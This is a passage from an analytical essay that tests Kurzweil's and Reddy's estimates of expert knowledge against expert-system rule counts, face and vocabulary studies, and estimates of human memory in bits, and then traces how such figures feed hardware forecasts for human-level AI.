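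The builders of expert systems had to write the knowledge down, so anyone can count the entries. Many systems stored each piece of knowledge as a production rule, which is an if-then statement. The rule counts are far below 70,000. XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers to order for the Digital Equipment Corporation, had about 750 rules when it went into service in 1980 and 6,200 seven years later. PUFF, which interpreted tests of lung function, did useful work with 55.

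Lenat and Feigenbaum, two leading figures in the field, regarded such numbers as normal. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they wrote that a program can become competent at many practical tasks with 50 to 1,000 rules. They thought that the same number again would take it much of the way to knowing everything an expert knows about the task, for a total of at most 2,000 rules. A year later, Reddy announced a figure 35 times as large.

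Reddy's supporters could answer that the tasks were narrow. An engineer who can configure computers knows a great deal more about them than XCON did. A rule may also combine several things that a person learned separately. If each of XCON's rules contained eleven chunks, the program would have had about 70,000 chunks. XCON had also grown eightfold in seven years, so its size in 1987 was perhaps only a lower limit. But growth by itself doesn't indicate how large a program will eventually get. About half of XCON's rules changed every year, so much of the work went into keeping up with the company's products.

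Medicine should be the field most likely to yield a large count, because a few programs tried to cover a whole specialty. *INTERNIST-1* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a diagnostic program for all of internal medicine, whose knowledge base took 15 person-years to build. The program covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results, with about 2,600 links among diseases and 6,500 relations among findings. Even if every disease, finding, link and relation counts as a concept, the total is about 13,000.

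That total leaves out the core of the program. Each disease has a profile that lists the findings that can occur with it and gives two numbers for each finding, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice scores 1 out of 5 for how strongly it suggests the disease, because alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice, and 3 out of 5 for frequency, because roughly half the patients have it. A doctor who knows this has learned something beyond the meanings of "jaundice" and "alcoholic hepatitis".

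A later program called QMR used an enlarged version of the same knowledge base, with about 600 diseases, 4,250 findings and an average of 85 findings per disease. Its size depends on the unit:

| Unit | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| Diseases | 600 |
| Diseases and findings | 4,850 |
| Links between a disease and a finding (600 × 85) | 51,000 |
| Numerical judgements about those links (two each) | 102,000 |

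Kurzweil didn't name the medical programs he had in mind. If this was one of them, he could have got 100,000 by counting the judgements, although "concepts" would be an odd name for them. The number of links better matches Reddy's estimate. QMR at one stage covered 572 diseases, and its makers had listed another 178 they wanted to add to complete it. At 85 findings each, all 750 diseases would need about 64,000 links, which is well within even Reddy's narrower margin.

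A program of this size may not have known as much as an expert. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases and considered it too unreliable for clinical use. It did about as well as the hospital's own clinicians but worse than the doctors who had led the discussion of each case. Some of its failures were errors of reasoning rather than missing facts, such as attributing findings to the wrong cause.

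According to *What clinical information do doctors need?* (1996), an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, doctors use some two million pieces of information to manage patients. That is 20 times Kurzweil's figure and more than 150 times the 13,000 entries in INTERNIST-1. These numbers don't really conflict, because a "piece of information" can be much smaller than a concept.

### How many faces people know

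Kurzweil gave faces as an example of the patterns that make up a person's knowledge. Faces are a good test of his figure because almost everyone has practised recognising them since infancy, and a face seems a more natural unit than a medical concept.

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, asked 25 university students to spend an hour listing everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture, and another hour listing famous people. On average, the students listed 362 people they knew personally and 290 famous people, by name or description. They were still adding people when the time ran out, though more slowly, so the researchers extrapolated the slowing trend to estimate how many people each student would have listed with unlimited time.

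People recognise many faces that they don't think of when asked to make a list. To allow for this, Jenkins and colleagues showed the same participants two photographs of each of 3,441 public figures, and counted a face as known only if the participant recognised both. Participants recognised about 4.6 of these public figures for every one they had recalled. Scaling up the recall totals by this ratio gave an average of 4,240 known faces, which the researchers rounded to 5,000. All the individual estimates fell between 1,000 and 10,000.

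The method assumes that the ratio for celebrities also holds for friends and neighbours. Only an enormous error in that assumption would raise the average 20-fold, to 100,000. A looser standard, which required recognising just one of the two photographs, raised the average only to about 6,000.

People might still be able to learn 100,000 faces. Jenkins and colleagues say they estimated how many faces people know and did not try to measure the capacity of memory. Most people don't get to know 100,000 others well enough to remember their faces. If exposure determines how many faces a person knows, it may also determine how many words or chess patterns they know.

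A defender of the larger figure could also count each face as several chunks. Knowing a face means recognising it from different angles, in different lighting and at different ages, and a program might have to store several patterns to do that. With 14 patterns per face, 5,000 faces become 70,000 chunks.

### Can anyone learn that many chunks in ten years?

The ten-year rule can help test whether these totals are possible. If ten years of serious work include about 10,000 hours of practice, an expert who ends up with 100,000 chunks has learned one every six minutes on average. The interval is eight and a half minutes for 70,000 chunks and twelve minutes for 50,000. If the practice is spread evenly over the ten years, the expert works 2.7 hours a day and learns about 27 new chunks a day to reach 100,000, or 14 a day to reach 50,000.

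All of these rates are far slower than the eight seconds per chunk that the chess theory assumes, so the rule excludes hardly any figure a forecaster might propose. To estimate the number of chunks from the rule, a forecaster would need to know the average learning rate over the whole ten years, after accounting for forgetting, repetition and time spent on other things. The obvious way to find that rate is to divide the number of chunks by the hours, which requires already knowing the number of chunks.

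The eight seconds is the time it takes to store one chunk, and is a poor guide to what a person retains after years of practice. Vocabulary studies come closer to measuring a long-term rate. According to Brysbaert and colleagues, a 20-year-old knows 11,100 word families, which works out at 1.7 a day if learning starts at age two. Counted in lemmas, the rate is about 6 a day, and in word forms it is nearly 11. So the chess player who learns 27 patterns a day, in under three hours, is learning several times as fast as a child who hears and reads words all day.

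That comparison makes the top of the range look a little less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Chess players study deliberately, while children pick up most words in passing. A new chess pattern may also be a small variation on a familiar one, whereas a new word has a pronunciation, a spelling and a range of uses to learn.

Adults between 20 and 60 learn only about one new lemma every two days. Brysbaert and colleagues' explanation is that the more words people have already met, the fewer new ones they come across. The slow pace therefore need not mean that memory is filling up, and scores in their test kept rising until about the age of 70.

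### A common limit or a convenient unit

Reddy and Kurzweil drew their conclusion from the agreement between fields. If the counts for chess, language and medicine are all about the same, the cause is presumably something about human beings.

A fixed limit on memory is the least likely explanation. Vocabulary keeps growing into old age, and the same person remembers faces, words and professional knowledge. A separate limit of 100,000 for each field would require the brain to divide its storage by subject, and none of this evidence suggests that it does.

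A shared limit on time is more plausible, and the vocabulary research indicates how it could work. In any large body of text, a few words are very common and most are rare, so each additional million words of reading brings fewer new ones. Brysbaert and colleagues calculated the effect for two imaginary 20-year-olds. One who gets all language from conversation has met 84,000 different word forms, including names and misspellings, while one who has read for 16 hours a day since birth has met 292,000. The reader has taken in nine times as much language but met only three and a half times as many forms. If other fields also have a few common patterns and many rare ones, as chess seems to, large differences in practice will produce much smaller differences in what people know. Experts who have each worked for about ten years could easily end up within a factor of ten of one another.

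On this view the agreement is real but loose. A forecaster may also need only an order of magnitude. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* defends rough estimates of vocabulary on these grounds, since they don't require settling what a word is. It uses 40,000 for words and idioms together. Most of the ordinary units considered here, such as lemmas, chess patterns and links between diseases and findings, give totals between 10,000 and 100,000, though the total for faces is slightly below 10,000.

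The case against the agreement is that each field can be counted in so many units that it is almost always possible to reach a total near 70,000. A 20-year-old's vocabulary is 11,100, 42,000 or 71,400, depending on the unit, and adding the 25,000 idioms that one linguist estimates the average adult knows to the 42,000 lemmas gives 67,000. One medical knowledge base contains between 600 and 102,000 items, depending on what is counted. In chess, estimates run from Holding's 2,500 to 100,000. A writer who already believes in a figure can find a match without being dishonest, because the unit that produces it will naturally seem the sensible one.

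Kurzweil's three cases look like an example of this. He counted the meanings of Shakespeare's words when the number of words was too small, and he took the highest available estimate for chess. His cases also leave out programs like XCON, which performed expert work with a few thousand rules.

A fair test would fix the unit before counting. Researchers could, for instance, use one learning program to estimate how many patterns it needs to match experts' recall in chess, radiology and music, with the same definition of a pattern in each field. If the totals were still close, Reddy would have a principle. The evidence he and Kurzweil offered used a different unit in each field, so it supports "tens of thousands, often" much better than it supports 70,000 or 100,000.

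The choice of unit also affects the forecast. Kurzweil multiplied his 100,000 by 100 to get from a profession to a whole person, so any error in the first number carries through in full. He then multiplied by a number of bits per chunk. Counting word families instead of word forms gives a smaller total, but each family contains more information, so the two differences can cancel. They cancel only if the bits per chunk refer to the same kind of chunk as the count, and Kurzweil used a single figure for board positions, word meanings and medical concepts.

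## Estimating a whole person's memory in bits

Kurzweil estimated a person's entire memory by multiplying an expert's 100,000 chunks twice, once to include everything the person knows outside work and once to convert chunks to bits. He measured neither multiplier. Other writers have used quite different methods, and their estimates range from about 10⁹ to 10²⁰ bits.

Some estimates of a person's total memory are functional estimates, which start from what people can demonstrate that they remember. Others are hardware estimates, which usually multiply the number of synapses (the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another) by the number of bits each might hold. Hardware estimates tend to be far larger. But the functional estimates also differ from one another by a factor of 10,000, almost entirely because they assume different numbers of bits per remembered item.

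### Kurzweil's million bits per chunk

If professional knowledge is 1% of what a person knows, 100,000 chunks of it imply 10 million chunks in all. At a million bits each, they fill 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 terabytes. (A byte is eight bits, and a terabyte is a million million bytes.)

Kurzweil gave no source for the 1%. He wrote "as little as 1 percent", so he probably meant the total to be generous. If the share were 10%, the total would fall from 10 million chunks to 1 million. A 40-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 234,000 hours, and would need to have learned a new chunk every 84 seconds to reach 10 million. That is about four times the pace of an expert who picks up 100,000 chunks in 10,000 hours of practice. It seems fast, but it doesn't rule the figure out, because a single conversation can teach someone a word, a face and a piece of gossip.

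The million bits is much harder to defend. It amounts to 125,000 bytes for every chunk, enough for some 20,000 words of plain text.

Chess offers a way to check Kurzweil's allowance for each chunk of memory. A piece on the board can be any of 12 kinds (six types in two colours) and stand on any of 64 squares. That makes 12 × 64 = 768 possibilities, or 9.6 bits, so a chunk of four pieces takes about 38 bits. The true figure is a little lower, because the order of the pieces doesn't matter and many arrangements never occur in play. Kurzweil's allowance is about 26,000 times the 38-bit estimate. He wrote of board positions, not small groups of pieces, but 237 bits are enough for any position, still far fewer than he allowed, because each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece.

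A master also links each chunk to moves, plans and other chunks. Pointing to one chunk among 10 million takes about 23 bits, so a million bits per chunk would allow each one 43,000 links, which still seems far too many.

The figure makes more sense for faces, which Kurzweil also counted as chunks. A million bits is about the size of a small compressed photograph, and a program might well keep several views of each face. Even then, much of what the program needs to recognise one face, such as ways of finding eyes and edges, would work for all the others and need to be stored only once. A working program can also take up much more memory than the information in it requires. Kurzweil based his figure only on programs he had built and was estimating the memory a program needs, while most of the other functional estimates are of the information itself.

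### The 2012 revision

Seven years later, in *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil put the memory requirement at about 20 billion bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits, roughly a sixtieth of his earlier total. His estimate of the computing speed needed stayed at about 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

The new figure rests on Kurzweil's theory that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy. Some respond to things as simple as the crossbar of a capital A, and others to qualities as abstract as irony. Dividing 20 billion bytes among them gives each 67 bytes, or about 530 bits.

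Pointing to one recogniser among 300 million takes 28 bits, so 530 bits would hold about 19 pointers. That number of pointers is reasonable if a recogniser is mostly a list of its connections to simpler recognisers and more abstract ones. Kurzweil used 30 times as many units as he had in 2005 and allowed each about 1/1,900 as many bits.

He also came to treat the number of recognisers as a constraint on people. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *can we reverse engineer the brain*, he called 300 million "very limiting" and cited as evidence the time it takes to read a book or learn a language. But slow learning could equally well mean that people take in information slowly and have plenty of room to store it.

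### Minsky's count by realms

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, based his estimate of how many things a typical person knows on everyday knowledge rather than expertise. *Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, divides this knowledge into "realms". If Charles gives Joan a book, the event belongs to the physical realm because the book moves, to the realm of ownership because Joan may now use it, and to the social realm because Charles may be hoping to please her.

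He then made rough counts within a few realms:

- A person knows thousands of words, each linked to as many as a thousand other items, which gives a million links or more.
- A person knows hundreds of uses and properties of thousands of common objects, which gives several hundred thousand facts.
- A person knows some people well and others only slightly, with thousands of facts each for tens of people, hundreds each for hundreds of others, and tens each for up to a thousand.

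Minsky concluded that people know perhaps a million things in each important realm. He wrote that it is easy to think of a dozen realms but hard to think of a hundred, so a machine that reasons as people do might need only "a few dozen millions" of items. He had adapted the argument from an introduction he wrote in the late 1960s.

The social count falls short of a million, with 30,000 items on the lowest reading and about half a million on a generous one. The number of realms is also uncertain, since Minsky admitted that clear distinctions between them are hard to draw, and one fact may belong to several. Still, his total of 36 million is within a factor of about four of Kurzweil's 10 million chunks. An expert's 100,000 chunks would be about 0.3% of Minsky's total, so Kurzweil's 1% was at least plausible.

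Minsky didn't say how many bits an item takes. He got his total in bits from the work of Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research.

### How Landauer measured memory

*How Much do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used learning experiments to estimate how much information a person's memory holds. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains the idea by likening memory to a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. An experimenter who knows what went in and tests what comes out can work out how much the line carried.

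Landauer analysed experiments by himself and others in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later. They often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, because a person with only a vague memory can still pick the right answer. To allow for correct guesses, they often gave the same test to people who had never seen the material, and the difference between the two groups' scores indicated how much the first group had remembered. Landauer then divided that amount by the time people had spent studying.

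*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, by Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi, explains that to convert test scores for pictures into bits, Landauer imagined the brain giving each picture a random code. One example of such a score comes from an experiment that Lionel Standing describes, in which people looked at 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each. They then saw pairs, one old and one new, and picked the old one about 90% of the time.

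1. Someone who remembered nothing would still score 50%. A score of 90% is what one would expect from a person who knows the answer for 80% of the pairs and guesses on the other 20%, getting half of those right.
2. Under the random-code theory, a person has to guess when the new photograph's code happens to match one already in memory. If there are C possible codes and N photographs in memory, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 1/C)ᴺ.
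3. With N = 2,560 and a chance of 20%, C comes to about 11,500. Picking one code out of 11,500 takes 13.5 bits.
4. People spent 5 to 10 seconds on each photograph, so they stored between 1.3 and 2.7 bits a second.

Landauer's own results for pictures were 10 to 14 bits per item. Merkle reports that the rate was very nearly two bits a second under all the experimental conditions, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical.

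That consistency is impressive, but the number of bits depends on the code we assume. A program could pass the photograph test with much less memory, because it has to tell old pictures from new ones but doesn't have to tell the old ones apart. In principle, it needs only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per picture to reject four out of five new pictures. However, people usually remember things about a picture that the test doesn't measure, such as where they were when they saw it, and the method doesn't count these.

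### From a rate to a lifetime

A person who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years has about 1.5 billion waking seconds. At two bits a second, that would be 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes. Minsky's ceiling for a lifetime was 4 × 10⁹ bits, which assumes 63 years of continuous learning without sleep.

These totals don't account for most forgetting. The tests came minutes to days after study, so the rate excludes what people forget almost at once but not what they forget over years. Landauer allowed for forgetting, and a simple model shows how much difference that can make. At two bits a second, a person gains about 42 million bits a year. If, for illustration, people also lost 4% of their store every year, the losses would grow with the store until they nearly equalled the gains, and a 70-year-old would have about 10⁹ bits.

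Landauer estimated that a person's memory holds on the order of a billion bits. He reached this figure by more than one method, including a study of how many dictionary words Stanford students knew, in which he allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each word. Coincidentally, Turing thought a machine would need about the same amount of storage for the imitation game.

According to Merkle, the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer thought this accuracy was enough for the questions he had in mind, including "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?"

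Minsky looked for people who might have exceeded two bits a second. His best candidate was a man with an extraordinary memory, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for almost thirty years. The man could repeat long series of words, numbers or nonsense syllables, but he needed a pause of three or four seconds after each item. Minsky put the information in ordinary text at about six bits a word, which at four seconds per word is about 1.5 bits a second, below Landauer's rate of two. Six bits is too low for a list of unrelated words, because context doesn't help predict them. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, which would put Luria's subject at 2.5 bits a second, only slightly above Landauer's rate.

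### What people remember and what they could remember

Lawrence Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) is a detailed critique of Landauer's paper, published in *Cognitive Science*, where the paper had appeared. Landauer replied in the same issue with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), whose title summarizes his answer.

The distinction limits how the estimate of 10⁹ bits can be used. What people remember, including faces, depends on what they have had the chance to learn. A person who has stored 10⁹ bits might have room for a hundred times as many. The brain may also need a great deal of machinery to find the right memory and apply it to a new situation, and recognition tests don't measure how much. Landauer's number estimates the contents of memory, so it can serve as a yardstick for how much knowledge a machine needs,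 but not for how much hardware it needs to use that knowledge.

Experiments with pictures support Landauer's caution about capacity, because they have not found a limit. The people who saw 2,560 photographs remembered about 80% of them, or about 2,000, after a correction for guessing. In another 1970s experiment, people looked at 10,000 scenes and then chose correctly between two images 83% of the time. With the same correction, they remembered about 6,600 scenes.

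Timothy Brady and colleagues (2008) tested how much detail such memories contain. They showed people 2,500 pictures of objects over five and a half hours, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen before. People chose correctly 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object. They did almost as well when it showed another object of the same kind (88%) or the same object in a different state or pose (87%), so they had remembered much more than the kind of object they saw.

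The random-code formula converts the 92% score into about 14,000 possible codes, or 13.8 bits per picture. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* reports this as an estimate that memory could encode 2¹³·⁸ unique items, which is easy to misread as a maximum. The formula gives the number of codes that would explain one score on one list, and the same score on a longer list gives a larger number. A score of 90% would give about 10 bits on a list of 250 pictures, instead of 13.5 on the actual list. A later estimate of 2¹⁰·⁴³ items for children aged four and six also depends on list length, so it can't be compared with the adult figure without knowing how many pictures the children saw.

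### The information in a language

Mollica and Piantadosi used a different method to estimate how much an English speaker has learned about the language by adulthood. They asked how uncertain a learner is before learning something and how uncertain afterwards, and counted the difference in bits. This avoids having to assume any particular code in the brain. Their best guess is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes:

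| What the speaker has learned | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sounds of the language | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| How each word sounds | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
| What each word means | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Structure of 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

The small figure for grammar comes from counting the ways to group the words of a sentence. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so identifying the right one takes one bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, so it takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for sentences linguists had chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English.

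Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi pictured all possible meanings as a space with many dimensions, in which similar meanings lie close together. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its meaning from anywhere in the space to a small region, though the learner may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. They used the distances between words in WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning, to calculate that this narrowing amounts to between half a bit and two bits per dimension. For their estimate, they chose one bit per dimension and 300 dimensions.

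At two bits per dimension and 500 dimensions per word, 40,000 words would take 40 million bits. For a lower limit, they assumed that a child is born with 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! possible pairings (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on), and picking the right one takes about 554,000 bits. The whole estimate runs from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and its order of magnitude seems fairly reliable unless it is badly wrong to treat meaning as a space.

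Their best guess is 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a child would need about 16 minutes a day to store that much. Language would then account for only about 1% of Landauer's 10⁹ bits. The estimate covers only the language itself, so it includes the meaning of "Paris" but not memories of a week there. It also leaves out some knowledge of language, such as familiar accents and which words tend to follow one another.

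### Ten bits a second

The speed at which people can process information also limits the total, since they can't remember what they never took in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and concludes that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second.

Typing is their leading example. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which means the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which carry more information. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar rate without the limits of the keyboard. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, equivalent to 65 bits, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, a rate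 of 11.8 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister's round figure of 10 bits a second summarises rates that range from about 5 for choosing quickly between signals to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate is 13 for listening to English and 39 for speaking, presumably because the two calculations account differently for how predictable speech is.

A person who took in 10 bits a second and never forgot anything would accumulate 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.8 gigabytes, over 70 years of waking life. Landauer's total is about a fifteenth of that, so it is compatible with this rate. Kurzweil's 10¹³ bits is incompatible with it, because a person would have to store 6,800 bits every waking second to learn that much in the same time.

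Memory competitions give the most direct comparison with Landauer's rate of two bits a second. In one event, contestants study pages of zeros and ones for five minutes. The record holder reproduced 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits for each second of study. In another, a record holder memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. A pack can be in any of 52! orders, so its order holds 226 bits, and he or she memorised nearly 18 bits a second. Both record holders exceeded Landauer's rate for short periods, although Minsky wrote in 2005 that there was no solid evidence of anyone surpassing Landauer's limits. They are the best in the world, however, and only had to remember for minutes. Their records suggest that two bits a second is typical of ordinary learners rather than a fixed ceiling.

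All of these rates count only the information a person uses for a task, so they may understate how much the brain stores. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. But the senses deliver far more information than anyone uses. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second. If the brain stored even a hundred-thousandth of that, it would accumulate more than 10¹³ bits in a lifetime.

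Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning of visual regularities adds only a few bits to a person's memory over a lifetime, because such regularities take few bits to describe. For example, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had seen lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

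The example is less decisive than it looks because the calculation assumes a learner whose visual system is already organised around the angles of lines, and two bits are enough for such a learner. It also has little bearing on learning to walk or catch a ball. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Neither the figure of two bits a second nor that of ten measures how much of that activity leaves a lasting memory.

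### Why the functional estimates differ

Dividing a person's total memory by Minsky's count of a few dozen million items of everyday knowledge gives the average number of bits per item. If the count is taken as 36 million, Minsky's ceiling of 4 × 10⁹ bits allows about 110 bits per item, and Landauer's total of 10⁹ bits allows about 28.

That is a believable size. One of Minsky's examples of common sense is "A string will break when pulled too tight", which has 41 characters. At one bit per character, it takes about 41 bits to state. Most of the other estimates of the information in one item are also in the tens or hundreds:

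| Item | Bits per item |
|---|---|
| A picture, recognised among others (Landauer) | 10–14 |
| The sound of a word (Landauer) | 30–50 |
| A chess chunk of four pieces | about 38 |
| An item of common sense (Minsky's count, Landauer's rate) | about 30–110 |
| A word with its sound, meaning and frequency (Mollica and Piantadosi) | about 310 |
| A pattern recogniser (Kurzweil, 2012) | about 530 |
| A chunk (Kurzweil, 2005) | 1,000,000 |

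Only Kurzweil's 2005 figure is far from the others. His count of what people know, 10 million chunks, was ordinary and slightly lower than Minsky's. At 100 bits per chunk, it would have given 10⁹ bits, the same as Landauer's total.

The other estimates agree less closely than they appear to in the table. Each row describes a different sort of item, and the figures leave out different things. The chess chunk doesn't include links to moves or plans, and the picture code doesn't include the picture itself. A machine that used this knowledge would need more bits than these, perhaps many more. But anyone who allows 10,000 times as much has to explain what the extra memory is for, and Kurzweil doesn't do so in his 2005 passage.

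### Counting synapses

Memory capacity can be estimated from the brain's hardware, without measuring what people know. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, cites the writer Forrest Wickman, who reports that computational neuroscientists commonly estimate the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes. The upper figure assumes 100 billion nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ synapses, and one byte per synapse.

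AI Impacts calls these assumptions simplistic. Its own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes by the same method. It still kept 10 to 100 terabytes as its best guess, because it couldn't tell whether the neuroscientists disagreed about the number of synapses or about how much each one holds.

An estimate based on synapses depends on the assumed number of bits per synapse as much as Kurzweil's forecast depends on the assumed number of bits per chunk. In the same 2005 passage, he gave a second estimate for modeling memory connection by connection. He allowed 10,000 bits for each connection, to record the pattern of connections and the concentrations of chemical messengers. With 10¹⁴ connections, the total is 10¹⁸ bits, which is 100,000 times his main estimate and over 1,000 times the estimate that assumes one byte per synapse.

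Counting nerve cells instead of synapses gives a much smaller estimate. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* summarises a calculation by Wolff, who estimated a raw capacity of about 1,000 to 10,000 megabytes from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ nerve cells, or roughly one bit per cell. Wolff supposed that the brain also compresses what it stores by a factor of three, so it could hold the equivalent of 3,000 to 30,000 megabytes.

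As a check, Wolff compared this with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Most people know only a small part of what is in it, but they know many everyday things that aren't. If this everyday knowledge roughly makes up for the parts they don't know, the encyclopaedia is about as large as one person's knowledge. In compressed form it fits on two CDs, which together hold about 1.3 gigabytes. Because that balance is purely an assumption, the comparison is a weak measurement of a person's knowledge and serves mainly to check whether the brain has room for it.

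Merkle objected to hardware estimates in general. He argued that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, and that its great mass of synapses may not all add to memory capacity. Many may be used for seeing, moving or keeping the heart beating, and many may hold copies of the same information. For example, a kitten in a room with vertical stripes gains two bits of information by learning that lines are mostly vertical, but its brain may have altered a very large number of synapses to record them.

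Merkle's argument is a good reason not to treat a synapse count as a measure of how much a person knows. It's a weaker reason to ignore synapses altogether, because the redundancy may be useful. If the brain recalls things quickly and reliably because it spreads each memory over thousands of synapses, a machine organised in the same way would need the larger amount of storage. Kurzweil similarly thought that the smaller figure would be enough for a machine that reproduces human abilities, but that copying a particular person's mind might require modelling individual connections.

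*The Computer and the Brain*, by the mathematician John von Neumann, gives the largest estimate, about 10²⁰ bits. This figure assumes that the brain stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime, and Merkle thought it almost certainly too high.

The table's total for ten bits a second assumes 70 years of 16-hour days with no forgetting. Minsky's figure is his upper limit for a lifetime at Landauer's rate. There is no separate total in bits for his few dozen million items.

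| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 pictures at 13.8 bits each | 3.5 × 10⁴ | 4 kilobytes |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of English | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.5 megabytes |
| Landauer | What a person remembers | about 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Minsky | Two bits a second for life, without sleep | 4 × 10⁹ | 500 megabytes |
| Zheng and Meister's rate | Ten bits a second for life | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 gigabytes |
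| Wolff | Nerve cells, before compression | 8 × 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1–10 gigabytes |
| Kurzweil, 2012 | 300 million pattern recognisers | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 20 gigabytes |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10 million chunks at a million bits each | 10¹³ | 1.25 terabytes |
| AI Impacts, best guess | Synapses, at a byte each | 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ | 10–100 terabytes |
| AI Impacts, own synapse count | Synapses, at a byte each | 1.4 to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 180–320 terabytes |
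| Kurzweil, 2005, by connection | Connections, at 10,000 bits each | 10¹⁸ | 125,000 terabytes |
| Von Neumann | All nerve impulses in a lifetime | 10²⁰ | 12.5 million terabytes |

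## Turning a memory estimate into a date

To turn an amount of memory into a date, a forecaster needs a price trend and a budget. The date is the year when the budget will buy that much memory. Kurzweil used 10¹³ bits, a budget of $1,000, and a price trend from the ITRS road map, a set of projections by the semiconductor industry. He got a date of around 2018.

The forecast date depends as much on the assumed budget as on the amount of memory. Kurzweil mentioned that Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer IBM was then building, would have about 100 terabytes of main storage, 80 times what he thought a person's memory required. By his estimate, a machine with enough memory would exist by about the time his book came out in 2005, and 2018 was only the year an ordinary buyer could afford one.

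### What Kurzweil's dates rest on

Kurzweil expected human-level memory to be affordable by around 2018 and all the hardware for a human-level machine to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which is how he arrived at his best-known forecast, that machines will match human intelligence by 2029.

The hardware date depends mainly on processing speed. Several estimates of the brain's speed fell between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and Kurzweil raised this to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. A personal computer of 2005 performed a little over 10⁹. To reach 10¹⁶ by 2025, the date his chart gave, the speed that $1,000 buys would have to double about every ten months for twenty years. He then made an optimistic adjustment to this trend, bringing the date forward to 2020 by supposing that people would use special-purpose chips, which he thought could save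 eight years, or borrow idle computers over the internet.

The extra decade rests on his expectation that neuroscientists would work out how the brain works, so that programmers could copy its methods. Price charts are not evidence for or against that expectation. Turing, too, had thought that storage would be easy to get and that filling it would take most of the time.

The forecast of 2029 therefore depends on the software estimate. Enough memory could have arrived ten years late without delaying anything, because on Kurzweil's schedule the software would not be ready until about 2030. He used the memory calculation as a check, and said it led to a date similar to the one for processing speed.

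### When $1,000 bought 1.25 terabytes

Ten trillion bits are 1,250 gigabytes, which cost $1,000 when the price is 80 cents a gigabyte. The computer scientist John McCallum collected the best-documented prices, from 1957 onwards. They are a fair standard for Kurzweil because his chart of disk prices, *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar (Constant 2000 Dollars), Logarithmic Plot*, lists McCallum among its sources. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues the series to 2026 using the prices of the cheapest new products on Amazon.

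Hard disks met the target at about the time Kurzweil's book appeared. Ivan Smith's figures, which The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* reproduces, put a gigabyte of storage at $1 in 2004 and 10 cents in 2010. If the price fell steadily between those years, it reached the 80 cents a gigabyte that the target required in late 2004 or 2005. By late 2018, according to HumanProgress, an 8-terabyte disk cost $199.27, so $1,000 bought 40 terabytes, 32 times the target.

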